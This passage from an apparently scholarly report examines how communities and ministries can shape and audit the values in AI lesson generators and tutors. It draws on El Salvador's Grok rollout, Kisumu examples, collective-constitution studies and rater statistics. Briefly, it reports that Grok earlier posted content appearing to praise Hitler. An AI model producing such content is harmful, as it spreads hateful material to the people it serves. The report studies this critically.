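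El Salvador's government has strong views on what schools should teach. The Tico Times' *Bukele and Elon Musk Bring Grok AI to El Salvador Public Schools* (2025) notes that President Nayib Bukele's education reforms include new rules on discipline and courtesy and a ban on "inclusive language" in state schools. In Spanish, inclusive language usually means forms such as "todes", which some people use for "everyone" instead of the masculine "todos". Galdamez (2025) reports in *El Salvador's Education Ministry Confirms AI Integration* that the education minister told lawmakers the reform would also replace the curricula and supply six million textbooks. She gave no details of how schools would use the AI tools.

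Suppose a pupil writes "todes" in an essay and asks the tutor to check it. The tutor could accept the word, correct it, or explain that people disagree about it. Grok will have a default, and the ministry could ask xAI to override it in the system prompt. Neither xAI's announcement nor Galdamez's account of the minister's plans specifies who writes those instructions, who checks the replies or whether parents can read them.

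Grok's record gives parents a reason to ask who sets the values in its lessons. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, xAI had to take down posts earlier in 2025 in which Grok appeared to praise Adolf Hitler. Those posts were on a social network, and a school version may have much tighter controls.

#### What the law covers

El Salvador's AI law, the *Ley de Fomento a Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías* (Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador, 2025), requires respect for fairness, transparency, inclusion and non-discrimination. It also created a national AI agency, whose director the president appoints and can dismiss for cause. The agency's risk requirements are compulsory only for systems that handle confidential, restricted or personal data, which would presumably include an AI tutor that records each pupil's progress. But the law defines bias as a systematic error that favours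 or disadvantages particular groups, so a story that simply praises the wrong conduct would probably not count as biased.

The agency's detailed rules are narrower. According to *Disposiciones relativas a la implementación de la Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnología* (2025), a summary by the accounting firm PwC, operators of AI for education must register if their systems are used for admission or certification. The summary doesn't list tutoring. The agency can't demand a company's training data or model weights (the numbers that determine a model's output), or require an outside audit of them.

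This last restriction does limited harm because an inspector can learn how the tutor treats "todes" without seeing any weights, by asking it 200 questions and reading the answers. The ministry could also require disclosure of the system prompt in its contract. The more serious weakness is that neither the law nor the rules in PwC's summary require anyone to check a tutor's values or publish the results.

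#### The rollout in late 2026

The wider programme began with ten schools in 2024 and was in 1,000 in October 2026, with the aim of reaching about 500,000 pupils, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026). Bukele wants it in every public school within 18 months of September, which would be early 2028, according to Carranza's *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa* (2026).

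It is unclear how many of these pupils use Grok. *Bukele anticipa "noticias fantásticas" sobre Grok en escuelas* (Martínez, 2026) reports that in August Musk wrote "Grok providing schooling in El Salvador". But *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (El Salvador in English, 2026) also names two other suppliers, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs. Kira's job advertisement *Implementation Specialist, El Salvador* mentions growth from 18 schools to 600. If different schools use different suppliers, pupils in neighbouring towns could have tutors with different defaults.

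Bukele's main evidence for expansion is a test on which 1,198 pupils at 171 pilot schools had results comparable to the German and Swedish averages in reading, mathematics and science. The test covered about seven pupils per school, so the result depends heavily on how the testers picked them. In Diario La Página's *Presidente Bukele aclara resultados de PISA for Schools* (2026), Bukele acknowledges a selection effect, since the pilot schools already had suitable buildings, internet access and communities willing to take part. He also credits teacher training and other support, not only AI.

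Grok's contribution is also in doubt because the pilot seems to have started months before the agreement with xAI. Minero (2026), in *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*, reports that the pilot had run for little more than a year and that pupils took the test in June 2026. Unless Grok was in classrooms before the agreement was announced, it can't explain the earlier part of any improvement.

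Lenders also have some influence. The World Bank (2026) approved a US$501 million loan for a programme covering grades 2 to 11, with payments that depend on progress in learning, effective use of technology and stronger institutions. These conditions are reasonable for a loan, but they give the ministry a financial reason to raise test scores and get the tools used, and no similar reason to find out whether parents accept the lessons' values.

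#### The case for and against the government

El Salvador's government can make a strong case for setting the values in lessons itself. Voters re-elected Bukele by a huge margin in 2024, so he has a far better claim than a technology company to decide what public schools teach. Courtesy is hardly a foreign value, and many parents may welcome the ban on inclusive language. A two-year consultation on the values in physics exercises would also do little for pupils whose schools have no physics teacher.

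Critics can accept the election result and still object to the secrecy. Enríquez (2026), in *La IA en la educación salvadoreña*, argues that officials present AI as a mark of modernity, rarely explain how they will evaluate it, and leave the views of teachers, pupils and parents in the background. Her essay examines government communication rather than classrooms, so it can't show what the tutor teaches. But her complaint about missing information is consistent with the announcements.

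Gutmann's theory also requires that citizens be able to argue about schools between elections, even when the government has a large majority. Bukele's party holds nearly all the seats in the legislature, which removed the limits on presidential re-election in 2025. Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026) reports that the state of exception that began in 2022 is still in force, and mentions alleged use of spyware against journalists. A teacher who dislikes how the tutor explains recent history may reasonably hesitate to complain in public.

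In xAI's announcement, Bukele calls El Salvador "a testbed for innovation". The test is on children, most of whom can't easily change schools. Iceland has been more cautious. Singer reports that several hundred Icelandic teachers are trying chatbots first, while pupils don't use them for now. Iceland is rich and has plenty of trained teachers, so its pupils lose less by waiting. But El Salvador could publish the AI tutor's instructions and a sample of its replies without delaying the programme. An elected government has the right to set a curriculum, and parents and teachers need to see it to hold the government to account.

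### Minorities within a community

If the Salvadoran ministry changes Grok's default on inclusive language, control passes from a foreign company to a local authority. But a Salvadoran pupil who uses "todes" is local too, and the ministry may have decided against her usage without giving her a chance to take part.

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka, in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), distinguishes the protections a group seeks against outsiders from the restrictions it places on its own members. He defends many of the protections and is wary of the restrictions. A Kisumu school that replaces Easter eggs with Luo examples is protecting its pupils from an outside default. If it also refuses to let a Muslim pupil write about Eid, it is restricting a member of its own group. The majority can do this without meaning to. For example, a set of problems about church collections may feel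 local to most of the class but foreign to the Muslim children. Article 30 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child protects those children's right to their own culture, religion and language, however few of them there are.

Unequal roles for girls are a harder case, because the community may choose them. The parents and elders who met in Kisumu asked for both girls and boys to handle money. Suppose instead that 40 of the 60 adults, including most of the women, had voted for the line about good daughters in the kitchen.

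Their case should be taken seriously. Families need someone to cook, and lessons that praise only paid work and exam success can make a mother's labour look worthless. Parents also have to live with the results. If a tutor encourages a girl to refuse her chores, she may face a furious argument at home, and the tutor won't be there to help her. Foreign experts have often been wrong about what African families need. An official who decides that the women in the majority can't mean what they say is giving them too little credibility, which is the wrong Fricker describes. In *Are There Any Cultural Rights?*, Kukathas (1992) also argues that a community may live by illiberal customs as long as its members are free to leave.

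However, a nine-year-old girl didn't vote and isn't free to leave. The line gives her a duty because she is a girl, even if her brother has more free time. Okin (1997), in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, warns that the people who speak for a culture are often older men who benefit from its rules, and that some older women help to enforce them. The custom may also be newer than it looks. The Nigerian sociologist Oyèrónkẹ́ Oyěwùmí, in *The Invention of Women* (1997), argues that Yoruba society ranked people mainly by age until British rule imposed a hierarchy of men over women. Other scholars dispute this, and it wouldn't necessarily apply to Luo families, but it is a good reason to ask how old a "traditional" role is.

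The case for the girl is stronger when the lesson comes from a public school. Pupils have to attend, so the school's approval carries the authority of the state. The state has also promised in a treaty to remove this kind of stereotype from its teaching materials, and a vote of 59 to one wouldn't cancel that promise. Parents can still teach a different view of daughters at home.

The restriction on the school is narrow, though. A story may still show Achieng cooking supper while her family thanks her, and the school doesn't have to add a scene in which she defies her father. Changing the last line to "Good children help at home" would keep the duty to the family, which most of the parents care about, without assigning it by sex. Parents who believe that sons and daughters have different duties will object that the new line takes sides. They are right, and the school should tell them so instead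 of calling the change neutral.

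## How a community can write its values into a lesson generator

Changing the kitchen line to "Good children help at home" fixes one lesson, but the generator may write a similar line next week for a teacher who doesn't notice it. A community that wants different lessons from the start has to give the generator instructions precise enough to follow. The Kisumu meeting asked for "children who respect their elders", which isn't precise enough because it could describe a class that stays silent or one that argues politely.

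### From "respect" to four statements

Respect is one of eight values that Kenya expects its schools to teach. *Values-Based Education*, an official guide, lists the others as love, responsibility, unity, peace, patriotism, integrity and social justice. Mutual respect between communities, races and religions also appears in the national goals printed in *Grade 5 Science & Technology Curriculum Designs* (2023) by the Kenya Institute of Curriculum Development (KICD), the country's curriculum authority. A KICD poster describes respecting different cultures as part of patriotism.

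Kenyan guidance describes respect as showing humility, listening to others' views, waiting for one's turn in group tasks and appreciating what others think and feel. These can conflict when an elder is mistaken, because humility might keep a pupil quiet even though listening to others' views might require the elder to hear the pupil out.

A value specification has to settle such cases. It is a written statement of the values a lesson should express, precise enough to guide and test a model. The one below is an invented illustration, not Kenyan policy. It covers a Grade 5 science lesson on why water stays cool in an unglazed clay pot, and two imaginary groups in Kisumu have each written their own version:

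| | Parents and elders | Science teachers and recent school-leavers |
|---|---|---|
| What pupils may question | Pupils may ask the teacher "why?" once she has finished explaining. They don't dispute what elders have told them at home. | Pupils may question any explanation, including an elder's or the teacher's, if they say what they observed. |
| How errors are corrected | The teacher corrects the mistake for the whole class without naming the pupil. | The teacher has the pupil test the idea, and gives the correct answer before the lesson ends. |
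| Whose knowledge is cited | The lesson credits potters and grandparents for the pot, then gives the textbook's explanation. | The lesson cites the textbook and the pupils' measurements, and includes elders' explanations that the class can test. |
| What must not appear | A pupil showing that an older person was wrong. | A claim that pupils must accept because of the speaker's age. |

Both versions teach that water seeps through the clay and evaporates from the surface, which draws heat from the water inside. They would differ if a pupil's grandmother said the pot is cool because its clay came from a cold riverbed. The parents' lesson would credit her with knowing which pot to use and leave out her explanation. In the teachers' lesson, pupils could varnish one of two pots made from the same clay, find that only the unvarnished one cools its water well, and tell her what they found.

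Two readers may disagree about whether a lesson was respectful, but they can easily check whether the teacher named the pupil who made a mistake. Precise wording also seems to help models. *C3AI* (2025) cites research in which training on a few general principles made assistants fairly harmless, while specific principles gave finer control over their behaviour. That research was about harmful answers, not lessons.

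A precise rule can still be a bad one. For example, the parents' ban on showing that an older person was wrong would exclude a true story about a young scientist who corrected a famous older one, which the parents may not have intended. Adding a reason, an acceptable example and an unacceptable example to each rule would help the model and next year's teachers handle cases that nobody foresaw.

### Collecting statements and handling disagreement

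Ministries usually rely on curriculum panels. The acknowledgements in KICD's *Integrated Science Grade 8 Design* (2024) thank the teachers and educators who served as panellists, KICD's own curriculum developers, state agencies and representatives of other interested groups. KICD's *Basic Education Curriculum Framework* (2019) gives such a panel a common starting point by setting out national goals and values in line with the 2010 constitution. Panellists know what the examinations test and what a ten-year-old can do. But the parents of one school in Kisumu have little direct say, and the finished curriculum is normally a single text, so readers can't tell whose views were rejected.

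A deliberative meeting brings in people without a professional role. Organisers choose a varied group, often by lottery, give its members evidence and time to discuss it, and then ask for recommendations. In Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016–18, 99 citizens discussed abortion, among other subjects, and voted by secret ballot. A secret ballot would also be useful in Kisumu, where a girl might not contradict her grandfather aloud. Pupils could also talk on their own first. The method takes several days, which market traders can't spare unless someone pays them, and a group of thirty can easily include no one from a small minority.

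#### Public input by vote

Larger groups can take part online. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this with 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population on age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and, after 30 votes, could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries, which left 275 statements.

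Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. Each statement's score was the product of the estimated shares who agreed with it in each group:

> score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in the written principles that the AI company Anthropic already used. This put the cut-off score at about 0.72.

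In the imagined vote, 40 of 60 Kisumu adults supported the line about good daughters. Suppose the software finds one group of 42 people, of whom 38 agree, and another of 18, of whom two agree. Overall support is 67%, but multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement gives a score of 38/42 × 2/18, or about 0.10, so the line fails. If 90% of each group accepted "Good children help at home", that line would score 0.81 and pass.

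*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule, because the principles most participants chose apply to everyone. The score protects a minority only if it is large enough for the software to treat as a group, which three Muslim families among sixty are not. It also doesn't protect nine-year-olds, who have no vote. The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. A statement that 90% of every group supports scores 0.73 and passes if there are three groups, but scores 0.66 and fails if there are four.

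A more practical problem is that a rejected statement leaves a gap in the specification. If the parents and the teachers block each other's rules on questioning elders, there will be no rule on the subject, and the lessons will follow the model's default.

Huang and colleagues used Constitutional AI to train a model on the public's principles. In this method, a model revises its own answers to fit written principles, then learns from a model's judgements of which answers fit them better. The resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's principles, and did equally well in language and mathematics. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely it followed what the public had asked for.

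#### Later attempts

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked prepared answers to sensitive questions and explained their choices. The countries included Kenya, India and South Africa, but about a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to read English. OpenAI drafted changes to its Model Spec, the written rules for its models, based on participants' disagreements with it. The company itself chose to adopt some changes, postpone others and reject the rest, without asking the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant.

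The makers of a Swiss language model worked in the opposite order, writing a charter of eleven principles and then surveying Swiss residents about it (*Apertus*, 2025). In 71.8% of responses, people said a chatbot should definitely or always follow the principle in question, and only 0.3% expressed strong disagreement. General wording probably explains some of this agreement, since few people would oppose a principle such as handling trade-offs openly. "Respect" would get similar support in Kisumu, but the two groups would still write different lessons.

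Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose keeping such disagreements in the document. Each provision would have one of three labels:

- A *settled* provision has no serious objections left after discussion.
- A *contested* provision has a main version and one or more minority versions, with a record of who supports each and why.
- An *underdetermined* provision leaves the decision to the people who use the model.

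A disagreement should be labelled contested only if it persists after informed discussion, the dissenting view belongs to a recognisable group, and the dispute is about values rather than facts. A dispute over whether pupils may tell elders they are mistaken would qualify, but one over whether cold riverbeds make pots cool would not, because pupils can test it. The same committee should draft all the versions, so that the minority's isn't badly written. The record would also show if one group loses every time.

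The proposal comes from researchers in Denmark, who tested it only in simulation. The process stayed stable when half of the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three-quarters of the committee acted in good faith. This result offers little assurance to a village whose committee may not meet that condition, such as one made up of the chief's relatives.

It is also unclear how contested provisions would work in a classroom. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that a model could present several positions, follow the main version unless someone selects another, or leave the decision to a person. A chat tutor could give each pupil a different setting, though someone would have to decide whether the parent or the child chooses it. A teacher with one lesson for forty pupils must pick a single version, and the minority's text then serves mainly as a reminder that some families will object.

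### Five ways to give a model the specification

Once the statements exist, a school or ministry can put them into a lesson generator in several ways, which take anywhere from a few minutes of a teacher's time to hundreds of hours of other people's time.

#### A structured prompt

With a structured prompt, the teacher provides local details before the model writes anything. Matthew Nyaaba and Xiaoming Zhai designed Ghana's Culturally Responsive Lesson Planner around this idea. *Glocalizing Generative AI in Education for the Global South* (2025), which describes a related Ghanaian chatbot, presents the technique as a middle way between typing a request from scratch and letting software write it all. The teacher answers the tool's guiding questions, picks from numbered choices or completes half-finished sentences.

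The teacher gives the planner details of the curriculum, the local language and local customs. The model then writes a lesson plan, and she revises it. One art lesson made this way is a 60-minute class for 45 pupils aged 13 to 16 in a named district of the Upper West Region, and its materials include Dagaare weaving and pottery.

This can change almost anything the teacher is asked about. Nyaaba and colleagues describe an early test in which the planner's Grade 7 science plan did better than one from ordinary ChatGPT on cultural relevance, accuracy and fit with the curriculum. The test covered only one subject and grade, with little expert review, and the specialists' later scores were more mixed.

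The planner's framework covers Indigenous language, Indigenous knowledge, ethnicity, religion, and community and family, but not who corrects a mistake. The Kisumu school could add its four statements as numbered choices, such as "1. The teacher corrects errors without naming the pupil. 2. The pupil tests the idea first." A tired teacher may still skip the questions, and if the model writes Dagbani badly, the questions can't fix that.

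#### A system prompt

Writing the specification into the system prompt saves teachers from entering it each time. The product's maker rewrites the statements as instructions, tries them on sample requests and corrects the wording. *GenAITEd Ghana* describes a platform for teacher education that works this way. The platform's system prompts set out each AI agent's role, the limits of the national curriculum, ethical rules and the institution's rules. A second layer rewrites each user's message to include the course, the point in the semester and the purpose of the request.

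A system prompt can change who speaks, how a tutor treats mistakes and how a story ends. Such instructions produced large shifts in the earlier experiments on cultural balance and pupil agency.

The method fails when instructions are vague or conflict. An instruction such as "Respect elders and encourage critical thinking" leaves the model to resolve the dispute that divided Kisumu's parents and teachers. The model is more likely to overlook a rule in a long list, and a new version may interpret the same words differently. A school that objects to instructions it can't see may not know what to ask the company to change.

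#### Retrieval from approved local materials

Instructions can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. With retrieval, software searches a collection of approved textbooks, lessons or recorded accounts and adds the most relevant passages to the teacher's request. Someone first has to digitise the collection and divide it into short passages. The software usually chooses passages by comparing their meaning with that of the request, as in the test of story morals.

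A lesson generator in Kisumu could then use a local potter's account of how she chooses clay, with her name and Dholuo terms. Retrieval is good for changing facts, vocabulary and examples. It has less influence on who speaks or decides in a lesson, unless the retrieved passages are complete lessons and the model copies their structure.

The search may return the wrong passage, particularly in a language the software handles poorly, or find nothing because nobody has recorded the knowledge. The model can also misuse a good source. Shiksha Copilot drew on Karnataka's textbooks, but its sample plan on reflection still contained two physics mistakes. If every mother in an approved textbook cooks, the textbook would pass that stereotype on to the lessons. No published study appears to have measured how retrieval alone changes the values in lessons.

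#### Fine-tuning on local lessons

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples. A ministry would collect many good local lessons, pair each with a request a teacher might have typed, and train the model to produce the lesson from the request. The model could then pick up habits that teachers find hard to put into words, such as how long to explain before asking a question. The ministry would keep some lessons out of the training set to test the result.

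A generator trained on the lessons would also learn habits that nobody chose, such as lecturing because a class is crowded, and habits that the specification rejects, such as praising only daughters for cooking. The ministry therefore has to check the lessons against the specification before training, and repeat the work when it moves to a newer model. The American experiment with practice problems suggests that even varied examples may not widen the range of tasks.

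Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning can shift the values in a chatbot's answers in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). For each question, a model judge picked the most traditional of four answers, and the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 on the answers it picked. When the four were ordinary answers from one model, the fine-tuned model's answers were more traditional than the original's 50% of the time, the rate expected if fine-tuning had no effect. When the four had been written to represent diverse values, the figure was 71%. A ministry that fine-tuned a model on lessons much like those it already writes would probably see little difference.

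#### Preference data from local raters

People can often recognise a lesson they like without being able to specify it. Local raters can choose between versions of a lesson, and engineers can use those choices as preference data in post-training. In the Llama experiment, adding training on these preferences to fine-tuning raised the figure for traditional values from 71% to 82%. With no training and ten of the chosen answers in the prompt, the figure was only 59%. That prompt contained examples but no description of the values, so it wasn't a fair test of a system prompt.

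The same judge chose the training answers and scored the results, and it agreed with people's labels on traditional values about 86% of the time. The experiment therefore shows what the training can do when the choices are consistent, but real parents will be less consistent.

Raters can choose only among the versions they see. If Brian keeps his money in all four versions of a savings problem, parents in Kisumu can't choose one in which he puts it in the family tin. Across 21 models, on average only 15% of sets of four ordinary answers included at least one that expressed traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

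Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the more varied method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 choices by 3,603 people in Brazil, India, Italy, France and the United States. For each choice, a participant picked one of four answers based on personal opinion, usually in a language other than English. Participants explained 44% of the choices.

The raters weren't representative of their countries. They came through a data-labelling company, which paid $28 to $90 an hour, and they needed some English to follow the instructions. Of the 1,192 raters in India, 69% were men, 74% were under 35, and about 82% had completed post-secondary education. The researchers also selected a group of 775 Indians balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education. Parents who left school early and read only Hindi therefore have no say in this data, though their children may use a tutor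 trained on it.

A separate survey of 15,000 people, designed to represent the same five countries, found that the values people preferred in a chatbot's answers varied widely within each country but only slightly between countries. Creating a national setting for Brazil by training on the average Brazilian choice would therefore hide most of the disagreement among Brazilians. Recording who made each choice would let a ministry see whether, for example, mothers and fathers want different things.

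Lessons would also take longer to rate than chatbot answers. The median Community Alignment rater made 67 choices. If 40 Kisumu parents each made that many, and took ten minutes to read each set of four lesson plans, they would need about 450 hours in total. A single school would do much better to start with four clear sentences in a system prompt.

### Who controls the material

Retrieval and training both depend on lessons, stories and recordings that people may not want to hand over. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which set out what Indigenous peoples can expect when others use data about them or from them.

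If a lesson generator used a Luo community's stories, collective benefit would mean that the community's schools gain from it. Authority to control would mean that the community decides which stories go in and on what terms. Responsibility would require the developer to explain how it uses the stories and to support the community's language and skills. Ethics would mean putting people's rights and wellbeing first throughout. The principles don't specify who speaks for the community, so an elder who offers a story may need the agreement of others who share it.

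Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, put similar ideas into a licence. In 2018 it collected more than 300 hours of recorded Māori speech in ten days and used the recordings to build speech recognition for the language. Under its Kaitiakitanga Licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship, Te Hiku acts as the guardian of the data, not its owner. Outsiders need permission to use the data, and the benefits should go back to Māori.

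A Kisumu school could record the potter on comparable terms, letting local teachers use her account in lessons but forbidding companies to train on it. The agreement would also have to cover the company that runs the model, because retrieval sends that company the text with each request. A licence can't physically stop a company from copying a public web page, and the school would struggle to prove the copying because companies disclose little about their training text. Keeping the recording off the open web would protect it better.

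The choice of method also affects whether the potter can later withdraw her account. If it is in a retrieval library, the school can delete it and later lessons won't use it. If a company has fine-tuned a model on it, deleting the recording doesn't change the model, and the only sure way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without it.

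## How a community can check the lessons it receives

A lesson generator may not follow the Kisumu school's specification, however well the school wrote it. Someone has to read the lessons to find out. An audit does this systematically, with enough lessons and readers to make the result reliable. A school or county office can run one without the company's help.

### Running an audit

1. Collect requests that teachers have actually typed.
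2. Generate many lessons for each request, using the same product and settings as the teachers.
3. Ask local teachers to write lessons for the same requests.
4. Put all the lessons into one layout, remove anything that reveals who or what wrote them, and shuffle them.
5. Have several local raters score each lesson against the specification, including people from every group that helped to write it.
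6. Repeat the audit whenever the company changes the model or the system prompt, with some of the old requests and some new ones.

Real requests matter because people who invent requests tend to copy whatever example they have just seen. In the pilot of Samiksha, a project in which Indian communities test chatbots, an example question about snakebite led contributors to write several about rat bites (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025, *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*). But real requests can also be hard to use. The researchers left out 260 questions from a chatbot's logs, partly because many made little sense outside the original conversation.

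The local teachers' lessons show how strict the raters are. If raters fail 30% of the generated lessons and 30% of the teachers' lessons, replacing the generator won't solve the problem. The organisers can also plant a few lessons with known faults, such as the line about good daughters in the kitchen, to see whether raters notice them. Raters also need some training. The raters in Samiksha became more willing to criticise once they understood that they were the examiners and weren't being tested themselves.

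Suppose the Kisumu school chooses ten requests and generates 20 lessons for each, and five teachers each write one lesson per request. That makes 250 lessons. If four people read each one for five minutes, the audit takes about 83 hours in total, which is a lot of unpaid work to ask of market traders. A county could divide the work among its schools.

The check uses 20 lessons per request to reveal homogenisation. If 17 of the 20 lessons on saving are about a child buying something for himself, such as a football, but only two of the five local teachers wrote that kind of problem, the generator has narrowed what pupils read. Raters who score lessons one at a time will miss this, because each lesson may be acceptable on its own. Someone has to compare the whole set and count who earns the money, who spends it and how each lesson ends.

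### What 59 clean lessons show

To estimate how often lessons fail, the school needs a different sample. It should draw requests at random from those that teachers sent last term and generate one lesson for each. Suppose it does this 59 times and no lesson fails. If the true failure rate were 5%, each lesson would have a 95% chance of passing, and the chance that all 59 passed would be

> 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

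This is just under 5%, so the school can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5%. The 200 lessons from ten requests wouldn't support the same conclusion, because lessons from one request tend to pass or fail together. The result also applies only to the kinds of request in the sample. If last term's teachers asked mostly for mathematics, it is weak evidence about history lessons.

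One failure in 59 would weaken the guarantee, though it would not show that the generator is bad. To allow for one failure and still make the same claim, the school would have to plan from the start to check 93 lessons. Raters can also miss faults. If they noticed only eight in ten of the planted ones, finding no failures in 59 lessons would put the limit at about 6%.

A failure rate below 5% may be good enough for a lesson generator whose plans a teacher reads first, but it is much less reassuring for a chat tutor. The class of forty described earlier received 300 replies in one lesson, and at a 5% failure rate, about 15 of them would break the specification. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 replies with no failures.

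### Pass/fail tests and rubrics

A pass/fail test is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the teacher names the pupil who made a mistake. Raters can answer it quickly, and the company can see from a failure what to fix. But a lesson can pass and still defeat the test's purpose. A teacher who corrects "somebody in the back row who never listens" hasn't named anyone, though the whole class knows whom she means. The test also treats small and large faults alike. In the Nepal study, for example, generic examples failed along with foreign ones.

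A rubric allows for degrees. The Kisumu school could give 0 to a lesson that shames the pupil, 2 to one that corrects the mistake neutrally and 4 to one that uses the mistake to explain the next step. But averaging the scores can hide a serious failure. A lesson that scores 4 on nine items and 0 on its treatment of girls still averages 3.6 out of 4. A badly worded item can also reward the wrong thing, like the one in Ghana that gave full marks for including Dagbani even when the Dagbani had faults.

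The school would do best to use pass/fail tests for content that must not appear and a rubric for the rest, and to report each item separately. Both methods miss faults that nobody thought to list, so raters also need room to comment. In the Samiksha pilot, raters chose "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for each quality and recorded a voice note explaining why. Voice notes also suit people who would rather talk than write.

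### When raters disagree

Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 lessons:

| | Second rater passes | Second rater fails |
|---|---|---|
| First rater passes | 70 | 10 |
| First rater fails | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 lessons, which sounds good. But each rater passes 80% of the lessons, so they would often agree even if they never read them. By chance, both would pass 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and both would fail 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, which makes 68% in total. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters fill:

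> κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so 0.38 is fairly poor. It is low because, as the table shows, both raters failed only ten of the 30 lessons that at least one of them failed. Those failures are what the audit is meant to find. Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If the raters had both passed 40 lessons, both failed 40 and split the other 20 evenly, they would still agree 80% of the time, but kappa would be 0.6. A school shouldn't compare kappas from two audits without checking the pass rates.

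Low agreement between raters can mean that the criterion is unclear. If the criterion is "The lesson is respectful", one parent may be thinking of how pupils greet the teacher and another of how the teacher treats mistakes. The organisers can test for this by giving raters some of the same lessons again a week later. If a parent's new scores contradict her earlier ones, the criterion is probably unclear to her, and the school should rewrite it.

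But raters may understand a criterion perfectly and still disagree. Suppose nearly all the parents fail the clay-pot lesson, in which pupils tell a grandmother what their experiment showed, and nearly all the science teachers pass it. If both groups give the same answers a week later, rewording the criterion won't help. This is the same disagreement that the school already recorded in its two versions of the specification. The school should report the two pass rates separately, because an average would represent a view that neither group holds.

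The organisations that advised the Samiksha pilot disagreed in a similar way. One valued a reassuring answer, even a slightly optimistic one, while another wanted complete facts with references. They also reported that community health workers liked short answers, while patients and carers liked longer, more comforting ones. Averaging those preferences would produce a medium-length answer that might suit neither group.

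High agreement among raters can also be misleading. Four Christian raters could all pass a set of problems about church collections without considering the Muslim children in the class.

### Model judges

Because human reviewers are slow and cost money, companies and researchers often use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output. In the Samiksha pilot, two model judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks, while people spread their scores more widely and marked answers down for missing information, subtle errors and awkward language. The two judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other, but each judge's scores had a correlation of only about 0.13 with the people's scores.

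The low figure could partly reflect inconsistent human scores. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, dealt with this problem by using 1,182 answers that three people had each scored. The answers were in eight Indian languages and covered health, finance and everyday life. Five models scored them too, and the researchers calculated the average correlation for each kind of pair:

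| Criterion | Two people | Two model judges | A person and a model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Invented facts | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Meeting the task's checkable requirements | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, the model judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the level among people. On the third, it was 88%. Agreement among several model judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Averaging the scores of more judges didn't solve the problem, because their scores were skewed in the same direction. In a separate test on health answers, training three models on human ratings made their scores more varied but only slightly closer to people's.

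Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the AI judges resemble one another because their makers trained them on overlapping text with similar methods. If so, a judge may share the defaults of the model that wrote the lesson. For example, a model that often writes about paid chores is unlikely to flag them as odd in another model's lesson. Using a different company's model as the judge may not help much. In the pilot, one judge's own answers were among those being judged, and it preferred another model's answers, so simple favouritism can't explain the gap between the judges' and people's judgments.

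None of these tests used lesson plans, and the newest models may do better. But the pattern suggests that a model judge could check thousands of lessons for simple features, such as a named pupil or a missing answer, after people have confirmed its accuracy on a local sample. Raters could then spend their time on judgments about local norms, such as whether a story treats a grandmother with due respect.

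### Popular votes

Another cheap method is to show people two unlabelled answers and ask which they prefer. Samiksha's raters found this quicker and easier than scoring answers one by one. AI4Bharat's *Indic LLM-Arena* uses public judgements to rank models on Indian languages, local context and safety.

Votes are a good way to learn what people enjoy reading, but headings, bullet points and emojis can sway voters. Voters may also favour sameness, as Wu and Piper found with story morals, and they can't notice it when they see one pair at a time. A school that uses votes should ask people to compare two sets of ten lessons, instead of two single lessons, and to explain their choice.

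### Tests that communities have built

For the full *Samiksha* study, which is much larger than its pilot, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues consulted 14 civil society organisations about health, law, finance and education. Native speakers then wrote over 23,000 questions in 11 languages, including English, and made about 150,000 assessments of answers from 17 models. The researchers again found large differences between people's ratings and those of model judges. Adjusting the judges to match human ratings made them more reliable, but they were still limited in a multilingual setting.

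The organisers paid their contributors, who earned 10 rupees per question and 20 per evaluation in the pilot. At that rate, 150,000 evaluations would cost about three million rupees (roughly US$35,000), which a ministry could afford. Evaluating lesson plans would cost more because they take longer to read.

Samiksha has two important limits as a template for schools. Its education questions are ones ordinary people might ask, not teachers' requests for lessons, so the results don't show which model writes the best lesson plan in Marathi. The pilot also drew its questions from a narrow group of 15 people aged 19 to 36, all of whom used chatbots regularly and all but one of whom had at least an undergraduate education. An audit in Kisumu that recruited similar people would leave out grandparents and parents who left school early.

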